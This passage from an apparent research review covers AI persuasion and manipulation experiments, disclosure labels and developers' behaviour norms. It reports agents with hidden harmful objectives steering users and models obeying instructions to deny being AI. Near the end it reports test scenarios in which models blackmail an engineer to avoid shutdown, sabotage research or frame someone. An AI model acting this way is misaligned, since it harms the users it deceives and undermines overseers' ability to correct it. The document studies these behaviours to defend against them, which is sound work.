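| Health | Non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did | Explicit steering reversed more beliefs |

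Explicit steering was clearly better on only two of the twelve outcomes, one for investments and one for health. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether emotional pressure produced those two differences. The instruction not to deceive may also have limited the version with non-explicit steering.

Gemini's advantage over the cards also does not show that it manipulated anyone, because people can ask a chatbot questions and may simply have understood the subject better. Results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants' beliefs strengthened less often, but they were more likely to act.

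### Why guilt can go with failure

In the same studies, people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in conversations where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. No cue was significantly associated with what people did.

These results don't establish that guilt and fear backfire, because the researchers didn't randomly assign cues to conversations. Gemini chose its cues as it went along, and it may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. In other research, though, guilt appeals that blame the reader have performed poorly.

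An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose ordinary arguments change the minds of 60% of open-minded people but only 10% of stubborn people. A chatbot identifies the stubborn people and uses guilt only on them, which raises their rate to 20%. The chatbot then persuades 20% of the people it uses guilt on and 60% of the others, so guilt appears to make persuasion less likely even though it doubled the success rate with stubborn people.

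The link with maligning could mislead in the opposite direction, because Gemini may have criticised other groups more freely when the participant seemed to agree or when the policy was easy to persuade people about. Researchers would need to assign a cue at random to find out what it does. De Freitas and colleagues did this with replies to farewells, and guilt had the smallest effect.

There is some evidence that models change tactics when people resist. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its answer, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of arguments,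 friendliness and claims to credibility.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, but the analysis of GPT-4's rhetoric covers only the 72 who tried to check its work. The researchers recorded what happened when people pushed back, but didn't randomly assign anyone to do so. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable choice. If models tend to use more emotional appeals after factual arguments have failed, those appeals will look less effective than they are.

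### Whether a hidden objective is enough

A smaller experiment, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also compared AI agents given a covert goal with agents given a covert goal plus tactics. The 233 participants considered imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying something excessive or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again.

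One agent tried to help. A second had a hidden objective to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of objective plus a list of psychological strategies. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Agent | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

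The paper's summary gives slightly different purchase figures (35.8% for the helpful agent and 62.3% for the agent with the hidden objective), but the pattern is the same. An operator doesn't need to know any psychology to turn an agent against its users.

The experiment provides much less evidence about guilt, because the agent with strategies used a guilt trip in only 2.4% of its replies about purchases and 5.1% of those about emotional problems. It tried to make people feel good far more often, in 30% and 46% of replies. The researchers report the mix of tactics only for this agent. The agent with just a hidden objective may have used similar tactics unprompted, as Gemini sometimes did, which would explain why the two agents were equally effective.

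The strategies may have made the influence easier to notice. When asked for feedback about the purchases, 28.9% of people who had talked to the agent with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the agent with only a hidden objective. These percentages probably correspond to about 11 and 5 people, a difference that could easily be chance. Most participants called both agents helpful.

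### Facts and political opinions

The best evidence on how well facts persuade comes from experiments on political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

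The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, compared with a control group. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the most of any instruction.

Moral reframing and deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens sympathetically and exchanges personal stories, both did significantly worse than the basic instruction. The result for moral reframing is evidence against the idea that automation will make it powerful, at least with models from early 2025. The instruction to use moral reframing may have made models appeal to moral values even when this seemed unlikely to help, whereas the basic instruction let them choose when to do so.

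The more checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it tended to be. On average, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.76, but with a wide margin of error, from 0.05 to 0.99. A model that makes more claims also writes longer and perhaps more confident replies, which may explain part of the gain.

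Later experiments tested this by slowing an AI down. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers then made the AI reply as slowly and briefly as a debater. It went from making about 37 claims per conversation to 12, and became 4.2 points less persuasive, which left it no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. People's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by about 7. Emotional rapport therefore seems to matter less here than information, although shorter messages reduced both.

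The debaters and other human persuaders in these experiments also reported which methods they used. Those who relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. They chose their own methods, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between randomly assigned instructions.

### Personalisation and accuracy

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information added only 0.43 points to a model's effect. They tried giving models the person's first rating and the reasons for it, and training models on details such as age, gender and political views, but no method added more than a point. This information concerned politics and demographics, though, and a system that exploits moral feelings may benefit more from knowing that someone is lonely or prone to guilt.

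In the same study, the researchers trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. A second model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This is close to the indifferent version of the choice rule, since neither truth nor the person's welfare counted in the selection.

With two of Meta's Llama models, this method of selecting for influence increased persuasion by 2.3 points. It also added about one checkable claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers didn't report whether it increased emotional pressure.

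Telling models to use facts reduced their accuracy much more. With other instructions, 78% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, but only 62% were when it was told to focus on information. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

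The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making many claims, rather than the reason people change their minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how persuasive heavy fabrication could be.

People rarely notice false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt it had lied. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

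### Getting people to act

Facts have less of an advantage when the aim is to make someone act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs, without revealing that aim. To sign, people had to give their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (8,000 participants) and 19.7 points in the second (9,950 participants), compared with talking to an AI about something neutral.

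The second experiment randomly assigned the models to eight strategies:

- Emotional activation tried to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of injustice.
- Anticipated regret asked people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- Planning helped people decide when, where and how they would act.
- Escalating commitment led them from stating their values to making a pledge.
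- Identity labelling described them as people who act on their values.
- Facts about the issue made the case for the petition's cause.
- Facts about impact explained what one person's action could achieve.
- A combined strategy let the model choose among all of these.

Facts about the issue were among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, which they increased by 16.2 points. The combined strategy did best (23.7), followed by planning (21.2) and escalating commitment (20.6). Emotional activation and anticipated regret, the two strategies closest to moral pressure, therefore had effects between 16.2 and 20.6 points. They may have worked a little better than facts, but no better than helping someone make a plan.

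Even the least effective strategy produced most of the effect of the best one, so the choice of tactic mattered less than having the conversation. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support a petition, but it increased signing mainly among those who did. Another fact about child poverty may add little for someone who already agrees, but help with the next step could lead them to sign.

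In another experiment, an AI that used facts increased donations far more than professional fundraisers did. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had collected donations for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people in text conversations to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Claude, which had instructions to explain what donations achieve, raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

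This doesn't show that facts beat emotion, because Claude didn't try an emotional strategy and the canvassers used whatever methods they liked. The donors also rated Claude higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions and making them anticipate regret. But they rated it higher on all 14 questions about how it had influenced them, so they may just have been recording that it had convinced them. Facts about what a gift would do for a child can also arouse compassion.

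### One-sided advice to experts

Selective arguments can influence people who know the subject well. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a test of the common assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent does the routine work and the expert makes the important decisions. In the study, 50 professionals trained in working out causes from data used Anthropic's coding agent to estimate whether an advice programme had helped a fictional group of farms. They then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

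Each analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin chose at random which option the agent would favour. Participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the agent made the best honest case it could for its option and had hidden instructions to change its position if the data clearly supported the other one.

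Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller (17 percentage points) and not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 50 people.

Following the agent may often have been sensible, because both options were defensible and the participants had limited time. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% done without it. The danger is that someone else could choose which side the agent takes. For example, an operator who wanted the programme expanded could have the agent favour whichever methods made the programme look successful, and the agent's arguments could all still be honest.

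The agent put no emotional pressure on anyone. However, the experiment can't show how much the agent's arguments contributed, because no group received a recommendation without arguments. In the trolley experiments, such recommendations worked just as well as those with arguments.

### Whether these effects carry over to ordinary life

Felix Simon, who researches AI and the news, argues that persuasion in a laboratory may not carry over to the real world. The design of these experiments supports that doubt. The researchers paid people to take part, and a typical conversation with the AI that beat the debaters lasted 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long discussing an unfamiliar policy with a political campaign's chatbot. Participants also gave up very little by signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus.

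The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later. In the debating experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up a median of ten months later. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

The best reply is that these limits apply mostly to mass political persuasion. A campaign has to find an audience, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. Users of companion apps may talk to them for hours. A user who returns every day can also hear the same one-sided case again before its effect has faded. Repetition could have the opposite effect if people tire of it, as participants in the four-week trial partly did with relationship-seeking models.

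An agent may also need to persuade only one person, such as whoever approves changes to a software project. If that person has second thoughts a month later, the agent has already got the approval it needed. Likewise, a scam victim who later stops believing the story doesn't get the money back. Weak average effects on political opinion are therefore little reassurance in such cases, although the experiments don't directly show how often large or costly decisions would change.

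### Selective facts, false facts and moral pressure

Selective facts are probably a greater danger than moral pressure for changing what most people believe. They had the largest effects on political opinion, and people have few ways to notice them. Someone may recognise "I need you!" as a guilt trip and resent it, but can't easily tell which facts are missing from a list of 20 relevant ones. Checking each claim wouldn't help much, because all of them may be true.

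Lying seems to matter more when a system has too few true facts to support its side, as with the booking assistant. The experiments on political opinion provide little evidence about such cases, since a model can usually support either side of a policy with true claims.

Moral pressure may be more dangerous when the goal is to get a particular person to act. The petition experiment suggests that emotional appeals can compete with facts in that case, and it tested them on strangers in a single short conversation. No experiment has yet randomly assigned guilt appeals or facts to people who are lonely or have been attached to an AI companion for months.

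Moral pressure often depends on a false claim. The AI in the simulated romance scam said it was ill, and the robot said it was afraid. Fact-checkers who looked only at claims about policies or products would miss these lies about the speaker.

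## Whether transparency protects people

Some of the influence in these experiments depended on what people didn't know. Participants in the simulated romance scam thought they were texting a person, and people who asked for advice about purchases didn't know that the agent was promoting a harmful option. The obvious defence is to tell them. But "transparency" can mean telling people any of four things, which should help in different ways:

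| What people learn | Example in a companion app | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | A banner saying "You are chatting with an AI" | People stop believing claims that only a human could truthfully make |
| Whose goal it serves | "This app earns more when you stay longer" | People allow for a motive to mislead them |
| Which tactic it is using | A tag saying "This reply appeals to guilt" | People examine the feeling before acting on it |
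| How it reasoned | The notes the model wrote before replying | People can see why it chose those words |

### Labels that identify an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested labels on written arguments. In July 2024, they had 1,601 Americans each read a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

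The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. Those labelled as AI raised it almost exactly as much as those without a label, and about one point less than those credited to a human, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain this result. Older readers were the exception, and responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

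The label may have made the AI more persuasive by calling it an expert. The messages also relied on evidence, which can be convincing whoever presents it. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more for messages that sound personal. An AI label would probably weaken "I need you" more than it would weaken a statistic about college sport.

Earlier studies of AI labels had conflicting results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds after reading it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed.

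Labels did no better in live conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which used facts to argue for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both saying that the chatbot was an AI. European Union law now requires chatbots to make this clear. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it.

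The label gave people almost no new information, because at least 98% of each group knew afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the group without a label remembered seeing one. A label could still help people who are mistaken about who they are talking to, like the participants in the simulated romance scam.

### Models that conceal being an AI

People who aren't sure whether they are talking to an AI can ask, but the answer depends heavily on the operator's instructions. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute collected 3,152 replies from people in 49 countries who imagined being in this situation. Only 31% of the replies included a direct question about whether the partner was an AI. In dating-site scenarios, where the question might offend a real match, people were less likely to ask directly and more likely to set a test such as a video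 call.

The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The role instructions didn't cover whether to admit being an AI. Individual text models admitted it between 8% and 92% of the time. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did.

The researchers then gave the six models that did best, three for text and three for speech, the extra instruction "Never say you are AI." These models had admitted being an AI between 52% and 78% of the time with the role alone, but did so only 3% to 27% of the time with the instruction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 admitted it almost 90% of the time with no role to play and less than 5% of the time with the instruction. The researchers also counted evasive answers as failures to disclose, so the models did not necessarily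 claim to be human in all the other cases.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes rules for when a model should admit to being an AI. A model playing a wizard could stay in character while the user plays along, but would have to step out of the role if the user asked, "you're still an AI, right?" It would have to answer truthfully even if the user had told it not to.

Rules like these would protect people only if developers trained models to follow them even when operators told them not to. A banner outside the conversation doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but AI labels are still least reliable when people most need them, because a scammer who controls the account has no reason to show a banner.

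### Whose goal the system serves

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also learned from their card that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and which position it would argue for. The card quoted the instructions, including the order to hide its aim. Opinions in this group moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it couldn't adapt to the warning.

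People who saw the longer card looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments more often and rated the chatbot as more manipulative. They were hardly angrier than the others, but they wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. A campaign therefore has a reason not to volunteer the information on that card.

The card disclosed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to conceal the goal together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Some people may also have reported smaller changes because they didn't want to seem easy to manipulate. In practice, the operator would write the disclosure and could describe the goal misleadingly.

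It is also unclear whether the people who changed their opinions less ended up with better-founded ones. The chatbot argued from facts, and some of those facts may have been good reasons to support the policy. A warning about someone's motives leads people to discount everything that person says, whether or not it is true. Some of the remaining 6.3-point shift may come from people who considered the evidence, fully aware of its source, and found it convincing, which is how rational persuasion should work.

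### Which tactic the system is using

General warnings about a chatbot's behaviour have been less effective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

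Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make things better. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't.

This is weaker evidence of failure than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, but their results can't rule out that the warnings made people about 0.2 standard deviations less sure of being right. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence a warning could have removed.

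Still, it may be especially hard to protect people from flattery by warning them about it. People who know that a chatbot is promoting a policy can resist its arguments. But if they know that it agrees too easily, they have to doubt their own side of a quarrel without being able to tell which compliments were undeserved.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that gives a more specific disclosure by pointing out manipulative words as they appear. The study's 488 American participants asked for advice from an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The agent had a hidden, harmful objective, such as steering people who asked about money towards risky decisions. It could use any of 17 tactics from Shen and colleagues' study of hidden incentives.

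About half of the participants saw an ordinary chat. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a tag classifying the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, how it might work and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

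Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Ratings moved towards the agent's objective by 15.3 points in the ordinary chat and by 3.3 points with the interface, a reduction of 78%. The true percentage reduction could be larger, because participants chose from topics on which their first ratings were low, so regression to the mean would have raised both average shifts without affecting the 12-point difference between them.

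The tags may not explain all of the benefit, because the interface also revealed the agent's hidden aims, and that kind of disclosure halved the effect in the policy chatbot experiment. Smith and colleagues didn't test the parts of the interface separately. They also measured beliefs only once after the conversation, so it is unknown whether people would start ignoring the tags after a few weeks, as they do with many security warnings.

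The larger obstacle is that the interface took its tags from the agent's own plans, in which the agent chose at most one tactic before each reply. It wouldn't have a real manipulator's plans, so it would have to recognise tactics from the text. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance, with scores between 0.01 and 0.11.

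A detector that unreliable would raise many false alarms. The experiment couldn't measure their effect, because no participant talked to an honest assistant. If tags on harmless replies led people to reject good advice, the interface could itself do harm.

Recognising a tactic also didn't always lead people to resist it. Participants with the interface went along with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and questioned the agent's motives in fewer than 5%. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could make people feel safe continuing to talk to a manipulative system, when the best response might be to leave.

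### How the system reasoned

Many language models write out their reasoning before they reply, and an app could show it to users. A companion app's user might then read in the model's reasoning that lonely people respond well to guilt. But reasoning that looks thoughtful and well informed may also increase trust without revealing the system's goals.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied how people react when an AI explains what it has learned about them. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, then sat for two-hour interviews in which they saw what an AI had inferred about their values and how it would answer questions in their place, along with its explanations. In one explanation, the AI concluded that a user hadn't voted in a recent election, partly because the user had complained of being bored at work that day.

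By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. The AI's predictions matched their questionnaire answers only moderately, and it tended to overestimate the value they placed on independence and underestimate the value they placed on tradition. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses apparent understanding of a person to deceive or misdirect them.

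An explanation of this kind can show why the AI thinks someone values loyalty, but not whose interests that knowledge will serve. A counsellor and a scammer could reach the same conclusion from the same messages. The study had only 20 participants and no comparison group, so it supports the claim that such explanations can impress people better than it supports any estimate of how often they do.

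A model's written reasoning can also mislead people about its motives, as when Williams and colleagues' model justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

The best evidence for visible reasoning comes from the interface that Smith and colleagues built, because its tags were a part of the agent's reasoning that users could understand. It worked because the researchers had told the agent to name its tactic before writing. Developers could ask the same of other models, but they would need evidence that the models name their tactics accurately, particularly after training that rewards replies that influence people.

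### Transparency as a means of manipulation

Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that disclosing information can itself be manipulative. The argument concerns FICO, a credit score that more than 90% of American lenders use. The public can find out what raises the score, such as paying bills on time. Wang had argued that people come to see these criteria as natural standards of responsible behaviour and stop asking whether the system is fair, which benefits lenders. Wang called this manipulation because it exploits a weakness.

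Klenk agrees that transparency can manipulate but rejects this explanation, arguing that people ordinarily tend to treat norms as objective and that keeping an unfair system secret would not make it fairer. Klenk thinks manipulators choose their means without aiming to reveal reasons, so what matters is why a company discloses information in one way and not another. On this view, a company that explains its algorithm in a video is manipulating people if it chose the video to make them like the company, even if everything in the video is true, but not if it chose the video because videos help people understand.

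A campaign that knew the results of the policy chatbot experiment could realistically show the AI label, because the label doesn't reduce persuasion, and leave out its goal, because disclosing the goal would halve the effect. Klenk suggests looking at which of the available methods an influencer chose, and this choice would count against the campaign. That seems right, since the campaign would be using a true statement to appear open while withholding the information that matters.

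But a label meant to manipulate people doesn't necessarily succeed. In the experiment, the AI label didn't make people warmer towards the chatbot or less likely to feel manipulated. The more likely harm is that regulators see the label and assume it protects people.

Klenk also gives the example of companies that disclose something only to comply with a rule, but his argument is less convincing there. His definition covers only influence that aims at a goal. A company that copies a standard label without thinking about its readers is indifferent to their reasons, but it may not be trying to influence them. Under his account, a company that sincerely tries to inform people but confuses them is not manipulating them, so checking a company's motives can't replace checking whether people understood.

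### Why an open guilt appeal can survive disclosure

Janice's father, Mike, makes her feel guilty about visiting New York. She knows who is speaking, what he wants and how he is trying to get it, which is everything a disclosure could tell her. She still cancels the trip, because her guilt comes from believing that her parents will suffer if she goes, and knowing Mike's tactic doesn't make that belief false.

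Disclosure works best when influence depends on a mistake about the speaker, such as taking a machine for a person or a sales pitch for neutral advice. It works less well against guilt, which depends on a belief about harm. If a companion app labels a message "This reply appeals to guilt," users can understand the message's purpose and still feel bad about leaving because they think the character will be lonely.

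A more useful disclosure would address that belief directly. The app could explain, for example, that after each reply the model computes nothing for the conversation until the user sends another message. This would contradict a character's claim to have spent the night waiting by the door, without requiring anyone to settle whether AI systems can suffer.

Correcting the belief might not be enough. Some people left the pleading robot on even though they knew it was a machine. Ibrahim and colleagues cite marketing research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. Disclosure can also add to the pressure. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain in which it made people more likely to follow advice they distrusted. Something similar might happen with a companion app if leaving after a warning felt like accusing the character of lying.

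None of these experiments tested guilt separately. The policy chatbot had instructions to avoid emotional appeals, and the main results for the tactic-exposing interface combine all the tactics. A direct test would repeat the experiment with Jessie and randomly add a note to the plea. One version would name the tactic, and another would say that nothing happens to the character when the user leaves.

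### Teaching people to recognise tactics in advance

Training could help where no label or tag is available. In inoculation, people see a weak example of a misleading argument and an explanation of its flaws before they encounter the real thing. Smith and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, in which inoculation and advance warnings increased resistance to persuasion by roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a prepared person would resist more than an unprepared one about 60% of the time.

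That research predates chatbots, which can change their approach when someone resists. There is less evidence about AI, and it is less encouraging. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson in AI literacy didn't make people rely less on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Spotting a wrong answer is a different skill from noticing a guilt trip, so the result doesn't show that training against manipulation would fail.

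Training can also make people less responsive to appeals that deserve a response. Small and colleagues' lesson about single victims, for example, reduced donations. Teaching people to distrust every appeal to guilt or compassion could have the same effect, so a course would need to teach them to ask whether the harm is real and whether they can do anything about it.

Klenk raises a different objection, that a focus on educating the targets of manipulation can shift responsibility away from the manipulators. The people who most need protection may also be the least able to use the training. A lonely person who has talked to the same character every night for a year would have to remember the lesson just when leaving feels unkind.

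## Norms and oversight against manipulation

An alternative to preparing users for guilt trips is to stop AI systems from guilt-tripping them. Developers try to do this through training, and governments through law.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave. Anthropic released its document, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influencing people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may appeal to emotions only in ways that are "accurate and relevant", and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. According to the document, Claude may be manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects them to be upset when they find out.

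These norms combine ideas that philosophers have treated as rivals. The warning sign is close to Susser and colleagues' account of hidden influence, while "accurate and relevant" is closer to Noggle's idea that an emotion should fit the situation. Jessie's "I need you!" fails the accuracy test, since a scripted line is no evidence of need. Mike's guilt trip is harder to judge because he hides nothing, so the warning sign may not apply, and his fear is relevant to Janice's decision, though perhaps less than he suggests. The truthful sales system would probably pass as long as it didn't select its facts in a misleading way.

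One of the document's examples concerns guilt. Someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, and the owner asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. Both statements may be true and comforting, but Claude has still chosen them for their effect on the owner's feelings. This is honest because the owner doesn't end up with a false belief.

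The norms are looser for role play. If both sides understand that Claude is playing a character, the character's false statements don't count as lies, so a companion character could say that it had missed the user. But Anthropic still doesn't want Claude to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest, and companies that build on Claude may not have it use deceptive tactics that could harm users.

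Claude's honesty norms cover only what Claude itself asserts. When a user wants help manipulating someone else, Claude is supposed to weigh the likely harm instead. Claude therefore has more latitude to script a user's messages to a romantic interest, since the harm to the recipient may be small or hard to see.

Manipulation isn't one of the seven things, such as helping to build biological weapons, that Anthropic wants Claude never to do under any circumstances. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. This preference is reasonable for emotional appeals, which can be fair or unfair depending on the facts. But outsiders will find it harder to show that a model used poor judgement than that it broke a rule.

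OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A chatbot that used guilt to keep someone talking would seem to violate both values.

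In summarising an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI said models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For emotional appeals, the difficult cases matter most. It is obvious that a chatbot shouldn't invent a dying child, but less clear how strongly it should urge a user to call a sick parent.

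The two companies also differ on whether the model should care about people. Anthropic wants Claude's helpfulness to come from "deep and genuine care for users' overall flourishing". In terms of the choice rule, Anthropic is trying to give the model a positive w. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is its goal as a company, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

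A model that acts on its own view of what is good for people might manipulate them for their benefit, as Irving did with Tonya, while a model that mainly follows instructions has less to guide it when the instructions don't mention a harm. The two approaches differ partly in emphasis, since Anthropic also tells Claude to respect people's choices and OpenAI now lists care among its values.

OpenAI has a simpler rule for teenagers. The version of ChatGPT it launched for them in August 2026 is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, according to Elgan (2026) in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*. That would rule out "I need you!" without anyone having to decide whether the plea was manipulative. Elgan argues that OpenAI could protect adults the same way and chooses not to. The best reply is that adults may knowingly want an affectionate character, though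 this doesn't justify a character that uses affection to stop them from leaving.

Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" because it risks obscuring who has the power to shape Claude and who is accountable for it. Courts can enforce a country's constitution against its government, whereas Anthropic writes its own document, trains the model on it and can revise it. The same concern applies to the Model Spec, even though it isn't called a constitution.

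### Whether ethical training carries over to new situations

Publishing a norm doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully meet the updated Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Spec. But a model can do well on tests that resemble its training and badly elsewhere.

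Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests put a model in a fictional situation where it could pursue its goal by doing something wrong. In one, an AI about to be shut down learns that the engineer responsible is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

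Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice.

The researchers then tried training examples quite unlike the tests. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked about as well as the best training on test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

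Training on cases like the test also made the remaining problems harder to detect, because it improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

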